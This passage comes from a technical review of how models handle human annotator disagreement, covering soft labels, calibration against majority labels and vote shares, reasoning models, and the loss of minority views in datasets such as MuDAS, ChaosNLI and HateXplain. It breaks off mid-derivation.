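None of these results establishes that a model can identify which items people disagree about, because a forecast can be close on average without that ability. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested for it directly with MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers labeled every comment as sexist or not. They split on 34.1% of the comments, which Bazaid and Zubiaga call contested. Carelessness was probably not the main cause, since the annotators correctly labeled 98.3% of the clear cases hidden among the comments as a check.

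Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on the majority label, on the vote shares, and with a separate output for each annotator. All three methods predicted the majority label almost equally well. The average Manhattan distance over the three dialects fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with vote shares and 0.470 with separate outputs, though most individual comparisons were too close to establish a difference.

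The average combines two opposite effects. Across the two models and four test sets (one per dialect and one combined), soft labels brought forecasts closer to the annotators' answers on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. A model that simply became less confident on every comment would show the same pattern. If it lowers its forecast from 95% to 80% on every sexist comment, its distance from the annotators' answers falls from 0.57 to 0.27 where they split two to one, and rises from 0.10 to 0.40 where all three agreed.

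Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether the models could pick out contested comments by measuring the probability that a model ranks a random contested comment as more divisive than a random unanimous one. Guessing would score 0.5. The Arabic models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple method based on word counts scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Some soft-label models flagged many contested comments, but only because they flagged far too many comments overall. One marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when only 25% were. Training with a separate output for each annotator didn't solve the problem, because the outputs tended to agree with one another.

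So a moderator couldn't rely on any of these models to select only the contested comments for human review. Bazaid and Zubiaga still prefer soft labels for that purpose because they improve the forecasts on contested comments, but those forecasts are useful mainly to someone who already knows which comments are contested.

### How much does a hard answer cost?

A model that gives a plain yes or no can't match a split vote. When two of three annotators say "sexist", the answer "sexist" is a forecast of 100%, and its Manhattan distance is

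|1 − ⅔| + |0 − ⅓| = ⅔

If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, answering "not sexist" scores |0 − ⅔| + |1 − ⅓| = 4/3. Any hard answer scores at least ⅔ on a 2–1 split, even if it agrees with the majority. When the annotators are unanimous, the right answer scores 0 and the wrong one scores 2.

This penalty is smaller than it sounds. About 31% of the comments in the combined test set were contested, so a model that always gave the majority's answer without expressing doubt would average about 0.21, where lower is better. The best score Bazaid and Zubiaga report on that set is 0.398, nearly twice as high. It came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra when they asked it how many of the three annotators had said yes. When they asked it for a plain yes or no, it scored 0.467. Of that, 0.21 was unavoidable with yes-or-no answers, and the remaining 0.26 came from disagreeing with the majority. Better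 judgement about which comments most annotators consider sexist would have improved the score more than any amount of hedging.

GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by calling comments sexist when the majority didn't. These comments were often religious advice about modest dress. The trained Arabic models more often missed implicit sexism. Both kinds of model had similar scores for predicting the majority label on the combined test set, which hid this difference.

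The choice between hard and soft evaluation can also change which team wins. In EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, six annotators of varied age and gender judged each tweet. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team ranked first on the majority label came only 14th to 16th when the organisers scored forecasts against the vote shares. On the task of deciding whether a tweet was sexist, the best score against the vote shares was 64.2 for systems that submitted forecasts and 57.3 for those that submitted single answers. Part of this gap comes from the built-in penalty for a hard answer. Even so, anyone who chose the top system on the majority label would have picked one that was mediocre at forecasting the votes.

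### Does reasoning help?

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them to do this by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts math or coding problems and a program rewards correct answers. Unlike contested questions, these problems have one right answer.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, examined how this affects forecasts of human votes. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which are known for this kind of reasoning, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. They ran the chat models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. They also varied the model size, the way of asking for a forecast and the use of examples, and tested the resulting 60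 set-ups on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

On items where people were almost evenly divided, the reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the chat models' forecasts in 70% of comparisons, but making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

To explain this, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different forecasts. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning covered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suggest that R1 reasons this way because it was trained on problems with a single correct answer.

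The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because four of the five reasoning models were smaller ones trained to imitate R1's reasoning without going through the reinforcement learning themselves. The harm also depends on the comparison. Averaged over model sizes, the reasoning models did worse than chain-of-thought prompting on all five datasets of divided items, with or without examples in the prompt, but about half the time they did better than chat models that didn't reason.

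The test on divided items also rewards one kind of hedging. Ni and colleagues chose items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes. A forecaster who said 50% every time would never be more than 17 percentage points off, yet every type of language model had an average error of between 19 and 29 points on every dataset. A model can therefore do well on these items just by forecasting a close vote. On randomly chosen items, where people usually agreed, the reasoning models came closer to the vote shares in 62% of comparisons. Confident forecasts do well where people agree but badly where they don't, which resembles the soft-label trade-off on the Arabic comments in reverse.

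A low average distance can hide a model's failure to predict which items divide people. In the same study, ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of human votes about chatbot replies, was off by an average of 9 points on the divided items, compared with 18 for the best language model. But on random items, the correlation between its predicted disagreement and the actual disagreement was 0.003. It had evidently learned that votes on chatbot replies tend to be close, but almost nothing about which replies divided people. On hate speech and emotions, small trained models did predict where people would disagree, often better than the large ones.

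Ni and colleagues got much better forecasts by asking a model directly for the percentage of people who would say yes than by asking ten times for the most likely answer and counting the replies. Adding examples to the prompt improved forecasts about hate speech but worsened those about chatbot preferences. Muscato and colleagues, who tested four smaller models on offensive language, also found that prompts with examples often failed to produce the full range of people's judgements. This happened even though they chose some of the examples because annotators had disagreed about them.

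### Choosing the best forecast or averaging them all

Best-of-N sampling is another technique from mathematics. A model attempts a problem several times, a second model grades the reasoning, and the program keeps the attempt with the highest grade. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the competition with ten attempts per item.

On two sets of mathematics problems, their version raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18%, but it made almost no difference on the disagreement tasks. On the sarcasm training data, a single forecast had an average distance of 1.00 from the human votes, where lower is better, and the forecast with the highest grade had 1.01. Always choosing the forecast closest to the votes would have given 0.51, so the models did produce good forecasts, but the grading failed to pick them out. Ruiz and colleagues noticed that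 the models reasoned more vaguely about disagreement than about mathematics, which made good steps hard to tell from bad ones. The models also wrote about ten times as much on the harder mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that both differences come from training that concentrates on mathematics and logic.

Averaging the ten forecasts worked better and reduced the distance to 0.91. Averaging helps when forecasts err in opposite directions. If 60% of people say yes and two forecasts are 80% and 40%, each is 20 points off, but their average is exactly right. Even when the errors don't cancel, the average forecast can't be further from the votes than the individual forecasts are on average. Averaging also spreads out the forecast when the individual forecasts differ, and Ruiz and colleagues found that it helped most on the items where they differed most.

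### When the evidence is a picture

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent open models that can read both text and images. It paired each of 225 statements with a short description of a scene and with the photograph the description came from. The same five annotators decided whether the statement followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither, and then did the same for the photograph.

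When photographs replaced short descriptions, disagreement among annotators fell for 63 statements and grew for 85, with no clear change overall. The models' accuracy fell with photographs, in one case from 83% to 55%, and their probabilities matched the annotators' votes less closely. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

The models were generally less sure of their answers about the photographs, but their uncertainty only weakly followed the annotators'. The annotators were seldom very unsure, and when they split three to two, their confidence still averaged about 4.7 out of 6. A model that reports how likely its answer is to be wrong is therefore estimating something different from a model that forecasts how many people will disagree.

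## What does calibration mean when people disagree?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. When people disagree about a question, researchers have to choose which frequency to use. It could be how often the model's answer matches the majority's, or the share of people who gave that answer. On the flying question, 60% confidence in "no" matches the share of people who answered "no", but it is too low if the standard is agreement with the majority.

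### Calibration against the majority

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. They take the model's most probable answer to each question and treat its probability as the model's confidence.
2. They sort the questions into bins by confidence.
3. In each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that match the majority label.
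4. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more questions.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and matches the majority on four questions in each group. The gaps between its confidence and its rate of agreement with the majority are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

Baan and colleagues objected to this measure in 2022 by imagining a model that always reports the exact human shares. Say that people are unanimous on five of the ten questions and split 60 to 40 on the rest. This model matches the majority every time, with 100% confidence on the first five questions and 60% on the others. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is worse than the flawed model's. To reach zero, it would have to report 100% confidence on every question, which would no longer match the human shares.

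The perfect forecaster is always right about the majority, so its ECE is 1 minus the average majority share. Its score therefore gets worse as people disagree more.

### The test on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on real votes from a dataset called ChaosNLI. Nie, Zhou and Bansal built the dataset by collecting 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). About two thirds of the items are sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, with the same three labels as VariErr NLI. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

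They also screened for careless workers. Everyone had to pass an entry test, and about 40% failed the one for the sentence pairs. After that, one in ten items was a hidden check with an answer nearly everyone agreed on, and workers who got more than a quarter of these checks wrong lost access.

When 100 new annotators labeled each pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought the first sentence entailed the second. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 thought the second might or might not be true, so a model calibrated against the original majority would have been calibrated against the wrong label.

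Baan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Its ECE was 0.14, while a perfect forecaster that reported the 100-vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. Temperature scaling, which here made RoBERTa less confident, lowered its ECE to 0.03, so by this measure the scaled model was far better calibrated than the perfect forecaster.

The figure of 0.25 implies that the average majority share was 75%. On ordinary SNLI data, where people agree more often, the perfect forecaster's ECE would be lower.

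### Three replacements

Baan and colleagues proposed three measures that compare the model with people on each item.

The entropy error is the difference between the entropy of the model's forecast and that of the human votes. It shows whether the model is as undecided as people are, but not whether it favours the same answers. A forecast of 60% "yes" and 40% "no" on the flying question has an entropy error of zero, even though people voted 40% "yes" and 60% "no".

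The ranking score is the share of items on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do. It ignores the size of the gaps between answers, so forecasts of 51% "no" and 99% "no" score the same. It also depends on chance when the vote is close. One ChaosNLI pair received 34 votes for entailment, 34 for contradiction and 32 for neither, and Baan and colleagues don't specify how to rank a tie.

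The distribution error is the total variation distance, or half the Manhattan distance. It is the strictest of the three because only an exact match scores zero. However, it weights every percentage point equally, so forecasting 0% for a view that 10% of people hold adds the same error as forecasting 40% for a view that 50% hold.

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Perfect forecaster |
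|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Entropy error (average size) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Distribution error (average) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but little of the distribution error. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, by its ECE on the test items, so the reduction in ECE was close to the most this method could achieve. After scaling, fewer items had very large distribution errors, but fewer also had errors near zero.

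A single temperature for the whole dataset can't account for which items divide people. Suppose a model gives the majority answer 95% on two items. People are unanimous on the first and split 60 to 40 on the second, so the distribution errors are 0.05 and 0.35. A temperature of 2.0 lowers both forecasts to 81%. The first error rises to 0.19 and the second falls to 0.21, so the average stays at 0.20.

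To see how low the distribution error could realistically go, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the share for each answer as a forecast of the full vote. These forecasts were much closer to the full vote than RoBERTa's, with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favors the samples because their votes were included in the 100.

Baan and colleagues also call the distribution error a proper scoring rule. Like the Manhattan distance, it rewards honest forecasts when researchers know the true shares, but not always when they estimate those shares from a few votes.

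Suppose they ask only one randomly chosen person the flying question. The honest forecast is 0.4 away when that person says no and 0.6 away when they say yes, an average of

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

A fully certain "no" is exactly right 60% of the time and completely wrong 40% of the time, so its average error is only 0.40.

### Calibrating to the votes

ECE can account for disagreement if we change what counts as correct. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, checked each answer against a randomly drawn annotator's instead of the majority's and averaged the results over 100 draws. Under this soft calibration error, a model with 60% confidence is calibrated if about 60% of people give its answer. The perfect forecaster scores zero, apart from chance variation in the draws.

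A change that improves a model by one of the two standards can make it worse by the other. Tao and colleagues made an artificial dataset with three groups of points. Two had a single correct label, and annotators split 70 to 30 on the third. Fitting the temperature to the majority label gave a value of 0.62, which made the model more confident. The error against the majority fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

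On ChaosNLI, RoBERTa was so overconfident that even scaling against the majority helped, reducing the soft calibration error from 27.8% to 10.6%. Scaling against the vote shares reduced it to 3.2%. Using one randomly chosen vote per item worked just as well (2.8%), so calibrating to people doesn't require 100 votes on every item.

These gains are smaller than they look. When Tao and colleagues replaced the majority label with the vote shares, log loss, which compares the forecast with the votes on each item, fell only from 0.886 to 0.862. This is partly because log loss can't reach zero where people disagree, but soft calibration error also lets mistakes on different items cancel. In the two-item example, the average majority share is 80%. Lowering both forecasts from 95% to 81% cuts the soft calibration error from 0.15 to 0.01, although the average distribution error doesn't change.

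Calibration to human shares can require a model to be less certain than people are. RoBERTa's answer matched the majority on only 74% of the items that Baan and colleagues used. On the rest, it chose an answer with fewer votes, so its answers averaged less than the majority's 75% of the votes. To be calibrated, it had to be less confident than the perfect forecaster. Baan and colleagues criticise temperature scaling for overshooting, because it took RoBERTa from more certain than people to less certain. But some of that overshoot is appropriate when a model can't reliably predict which answer most people prefer.

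### When hedging everywhere looks like calibration

A model can also get a low soft calibration error by hedging on everything. Suppose five annotators judge ten tweets. All five say yes to three of the tweets and no to another three. Of the four contested tweets, two get three yes votes each and the other two get two each. A model that forecasts 50% for every tweet is 10 points off on the contested tweets and 50 points off on the unanimous ones, but its soft calibration error is zero because half of all the votes were yes.

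*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) added a check for this problem. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. For example, one Twitter user rejects the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, and readers must supply the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five annotators looked for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, and disagreed on 37% of them.

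The check, called consensus separation, is the average forecast for tweets in which everyone saw an enthymeme minus the average for tweets in which nobody did. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.

| Training method | Soft calibration error | Consensus separation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.083 | 0.313 |
| Vote shares | 0.114 | 0.188 |
| Vote counts (betabin) | 0.017 | 0.286 |

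Betabin, a model that Pastor and Oostdijk designed to predict the number of votes, had almost perfect soft calibration. Yet its average forecasts for the two kinds of unanimous tweet were only 29 percentage points apart, when they should have been 100 apart. The model trained on majority labels separated them slightly better, even though its calibration was worse.

The models also hedged unevenly. In 81% of the tweets where at least four annotators saw an enthymeme, none of the models Pastor and Oostdijk compared gave it a probability of 65% or more. Where at least four saw none, the models failed to commit to that answer in only 36% of the tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk found that the models relied on explicit signs of argument, such as a stated judgment with a reason, and missed links that readers filled in. A forecast near 50% for a tweet with such a missed link reflects the model's failure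 to follow the argument, since the readers mostly agreed.

### Do language models' probabilities follow human disagreement?

Researchers can get a forecast from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no", by sampling its answer several times and counting how often it says yes, or by asking it what percentage of people would say yes. These methods can give quite different results.

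*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) compared all three using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 101 items from each of three datasets of abusive or offensive language. It also varied the sampling temperature, which works like the constant in temperature scaling but affects which word the model picks. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, and higher settings make its answers more varied. The table shows the average distribution error.

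| Method | Posts about Brexit | Conversations with chatbots | Posts on several topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Ten samples, temperature near 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Ten samples, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Ten samples, temperature 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Word probabilities, temperature near 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Stated percentages did much worse than the other methods, mainly because the model failed to identify items that all annotators agreed on. Temperature mattered far less. The highest setting helped most on the posts about several topics, where annotators were unanimous only 42% of the time, and hurt results on the chatbot conversations, where they were unanimous 86% of the time. Soft labels showed the same trade-off on the Arabic comments. Most of the chatbot conversations had only two or three annotators, so few that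 the distribution error favours overconfident forecasts.

Pavlovic and Poesio also found items on which the model's entropy equalled the annotators' but its probabilities were far from theirs, a mismatch that the entropy error cannot detect.

With the newer models that Ni and colleagues tested, stated percentages beat repeated samples in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and 98% on divided ones. Part of the difference may come from their sampling prompt, which asked for the most likely label. A model that knows people split 60 to 40 should then give the majority's answer all ten times, so the count of answers measures how sure the model is about the majority, not how many people disagree. Consistent with this, sampling was better at predicting the majority label. Pavlovic and Poesio asked only whether a text was offensive. The two studies also used different models, so neither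 study shows which method is best in general.

More recent evidence also points to a partial match. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how often 13 language models agreed with a human coder whose label was withheld. In studies where people were fairly consistent, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones, so the models differed from people mostly where people differed from each other. This doesn't show that the models can predict how people will split, because anyone would find it harder to match a single coder on a text that divides coders. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites another 2026 study that compared the distributions of model and human labels and found partial agreement that varied by model.

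### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

A probability of 60% can reflect disagreement among people or the model's own uncertainty, and the number alone doesn't show which. A model may give "no" 60% on the flying question because it correctly predicts that four in ten people would say yes, in which case its response should tell the user that people differ. On a blurred photograph, it may give "dog" 60% because it can't determine whether people who saw the animal clearly would all say "dog" or all say "wolf". Its response should then request a better picture.

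A common explanation of calibration is that an event given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the model is right or that a person chooses a particular label. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers use the same probabilities for both, often without saying which they mean. It recommends using the model's probabilities for the share of people who choose each label, and building a separate component to predict the model's errors.

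*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that the forecast alone can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Any forecast over K answers might match the true shares exactly, in which case the model has made no error. But everyone might instead give the answer with the lowest forecast probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least log K. Any confidence score calculated only from the forecast is the same in both cases.

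They then tested existing uncertainty measures on questions with one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack (insulin), and on questions with several. They scored each measure on how well it ranked questions by how far the model's forecast was from the truth. Guessing the order would score 0.5. One popular measure, which looks at how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.91 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions with one right answer, but only 0.55 and 0.66 on two sets that included questions with several right answers.

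Tomov and colleagues estimated the true share of each answer from how often Wikipedia mentions it. For the task of naming a princess in *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%, although nobody disputes that both are princesses. The experiment therefore covers only questions with several correct answers, while the proof also covers conflicting opinions.

Separating the two requires information beyond the forecast. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous. Adding its output to standard uncertainty measures made them better at predicting a model's errors. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes listing the plausible readings of a question before the model answers it, since different readings can lead to the same answer and hide the ambiguity. Listing the readings would help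 with a question like "Who won the championship in 2024?", but not with the flying question, which people can understand in the same way and still answer differently.

Betabin instead forecasts how likely each possible vote share is. Two forecasts for a tweet can both average 50% yes but predict different patterns of votes. If the forecast is concentrated near 50%, two or three of the five annotators will probably say yes. If it is split evenly between 0% and 100%, all five should agree, but either answer is equally likely. Training the model to distinguish these forecasts takes at least two votes on the same item, because a single vote is equally likely to be yes under both.

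## Where do minority views get lost?

Minority-view erasure is the disappearance from a model's outputs of answers that a minority of people hold. Researchers may never ask anyone who holds such an answer, or may discard it when they merge the annotators' answers into a label by majority vote. The model may also learn how common the answer is but never give it, because it always outputs the most probable one. If the score compares each output only with the majority's answer, nobody will notice the loss.

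### The same 30% every time

Suppose ten annotators answer 1,000 yes/no questions, and on every question seven give one answer and three give the other. A model trained on soft labels learns these shares perfectly. If it always outputs the more probable answer, it gives the majority's answer on all 1,000 questions, and the minority's answer never appears.

The shares also don't show which three annotators were in the minority. The soft labels are identical whether the same three are in the minority every time or each of the ten is in the minority on 300 questions.

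| | The same three people always dissent | All ten take turns dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's share on each question | 30% | 30% |
| Times the model gives the minority's answer | 0 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy against the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Average agreement with the annotators | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with the annotator it matches least | 0% | 70% |

If the model drew each answer at random from the forecast, it would give the minority's answer on about 300 questions. If the same three people always dissent, the model would agree with them 30% of the time and with the other seven 70% of the time. Its average agreement with the annotators would fall from 70% to 58%. To find out whether the dissenters are always the same people, researchers need data that record who gave each answer.

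### Who gets asked

People with direct experience of a subject can be scarce among annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities under discussion judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Crowdwork platforms have few annotators from those communities, and the others would outvote them.

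Researchers also choose which of the available annotators to keep. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset of hateful and offensive posts used in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. To build it, the researchers gave 621 crowd workers a trial set of 20 posts and kept the 253 who classified them accurately. A trial like this removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones whose threshold for hate is unusually high or low. Attention checks carry a similar risk because, according to earlier work cited in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), genuine annotators sometimes fail them for innocent reasons.

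With few annotators per item, chance removes more of the minority. Suppose that a fifth of all annotators belong to a group that sees certain items differently from everyone else, and that researchers choose five annotators at random for each item. On 1,000 such items,

- about 328 get no annotator from the group
- about 614 get at least one, but the others outvote them
- about 58 get the group's answer as their majority label

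Roughly a third of the loss happens before the votes are counted. Most of the rest happens during the count, even though the pool represents the group fairly.

### How votes become labels

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this situation with 150 annotators split 80 to 20, 500 items and five votes per item. They compared majority voting with four statistical methods that weight each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability. All five methods recovered the larger group's answers well, but they lost more of the smaller group's answers as the share of divisive items rose.

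The weighting methods fail because they treat disagreement with the consensus as evidence of carelessness. In the simulation, reliability estimates from MACE, one of these methods, correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' true reliability, while those from NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues' method, correlated at 0.81. NUTMEG assumes that each item has one true label per group, and that every annotator either gives their group's label or answers at random. A lone dissenter then looks careless only if the rest of their own group disagrees with them. NUTMEG recovered most of the smaller group's labels, but it requires data on which group each annotator belongs to, and it treats dissent within a group as noise.

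Real annotators also differ in how well the majority label represents them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured each annotator's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of the 82 people who labelled Reddit comments for disgust, 27 scored below 0.3. In a study of sentiment with 1,481 annotators, about a third had similarly low agreement. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference, while differences by gender and politics were not.

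*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. The sentiment data support a weaker claim, because the racial gap was 0.05 while scores within each group had a standard deviation of more than 0.25. Most of the variation was therefore between individuals, some of whom may simply have been careless.

Rules for ties also affect which views are lost. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of hate speech data in African languages in which some posts had four annotators. Posts that split them two to two were labelled "hate", the stricter pair's choice. Mathew and colleagues instead excluded the most disputed HateXplain posts, the 919 on which all three annotators chose different labels.

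### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues postponed merging annotators' answers by training a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. The model uses BERT, a language model shared across all annotators, to turn a post into a list of numbers. A separate output layer, or head, for each annotator then turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training on a post adjusts BERT and the heads of the people who labelled it. For a new post, the model takes a vote across all the heads' predictions.

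The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech, with at least three per post. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged. Measured against the majority label, the model with separate heads scored 59.5, compared with 57.3 for one trained on majority labels. Training a whole model for each annotator took seven times as long and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

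The advantage didn't carry over reliably to other data. On six emotions in Reddit comments, separate heads did better on two and worse on four, mostly by small margins. Some of the 82 heads were trained without any positive examples of the emotion they were supposed to detect. But on the Gab posts and nearly all the emotions, disagreement among the heads tracked disagreement among annotators better than an ordinary model's confidence did.

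The final vote still merges the answers. In the example with 1,000 questions, ten perfect heads would vote seven to three on every question, and the output would always be the majority's answer. But the dissent still exists inside the model, and a developer can use it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts on which the heads disagree to human moderators, or adjusting the predictions to the values of different communities.

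Belay and colleagues reduced the number of heads by grouping annotators who tend to agree. In their Nigerian Pidgin data, eleven annotators formed groups of three, three and five, and each group's majority vote became its label. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report better classification than with majority labels or one head per annotator. But they too measured success against the majority label, so the improvement shows that grouping helps predict the majority, not that it preserves minority views.

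### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tested whether soft labels or separate heads help on disputed posts. Three annotators had labelled each HateXplain post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. The study trained one BERT model on majority labels, one on vote shares (the soft labels), and one with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. This last model averaged its heads' probabilities.

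For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The study calls these boundary cases. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
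| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels gave no statistically significant gain on any type of disputed post. Separate heads made the model less confident in its errors but also less accurate on disputed posts. The study concludes that no change in training can repair the labels, so they have to be fixed during annotation. It recommends replacing the split between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm, and using annotators from the communities that the posts target.

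### What the accuracy gap measures

The results don't fully support that conclusion. The concentration at the boundary is modest, since at least one annotator had called the post normal in the other 57.4% of disputes. The chi-squared test offered as support shows only that disagreement was more common on offensive posts (67.9%) than on hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%). "Offensive" is the middle category, so annotators can confuse it with either neighbour, and it could attract the most disagreement even if every disagreement were a mistake.

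The accuracy figures can't show whether the models reproduced minority views, because they count the dissenter's label as wrong. Three-way splits had already been removed, so every disputed post had two annotators who agreed and one who dissented. The models gave the dissenter's label on 29.1% of these posts with hard labels, 30.8% with soft labels and 30.7% with separate heads, so neither alternative made much difference. The study describes the remaining 70% or so as agreement with the majority, but its accuracy figures show that the models matched the majority on 55% to 58% of disputed posts. On the other 12% to 15%, they gave a label that none of the three annotators had chosen.

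Part of the gap in scores between agreed and disputed posts would appear even with an ideal model. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, and that a model always gives the more popular answer, "hateful". Three random annotators are unanimous for "hateful" with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and for "offensive" with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The model therefore scores 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064) = 77% on unanimous posts and 60% on posts that split two to one. This gap of 17 points, compared with 22 in the study, comes entirely from how few people voted.

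Averaging the separate heads' predictions merges the annotators' views again, as the study notes. The study attributes this averaging to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, but they had the heads vote. The study doesn't report how well each head predicted its own annotator, so the fall to 24.5% on offensive posts could come from poorly trained heads or from the averaging. The lower confidence in wrong answers could also just mean that the model was less confident in all its answers.

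Three votes are also too few to distinguish dissent from error. The study's main evidence against error is the overlap in the words that annotators highlighted. In 58.2% of pairs who chose different labels, both annotators highlighted more than half of the words that either did. But Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights after the vote, to justify the final label, and couldn't always get them from the original annotators. Someone who had voted "offensive" may have been marking the words that made the post hateful to others, so the overlap is weak evidence about why anyone dissented.

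Some of the majority labels look wrong as well. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts where a model's prediction differed from the label, and found labelling problems in 335. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. The researchers reviewed only these disagreements, and their judgments are also opinions, but the finding makes it harder to treat the majority label as the truth on disputed posts.

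The study didn't test its proposals, though they may still be good. A graded scale would record how far apart annotators are, but a platform that removes hateful posts would still have to choose a cutoff for removal.

### Scoring a decision against every annotator

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a scoring method that counts the people a decision overrules. It compares the model's single answer with each annotator's view, after adjusting for votes that people would not stand by.

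The adjustment relies on annotators who judged the same item twice. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item many times. Let p be the chance that a vote differs from the voter's primary label. With two possible labels, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two votes is off, which happens at a rate of

r = 2p(1 − p)

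and so

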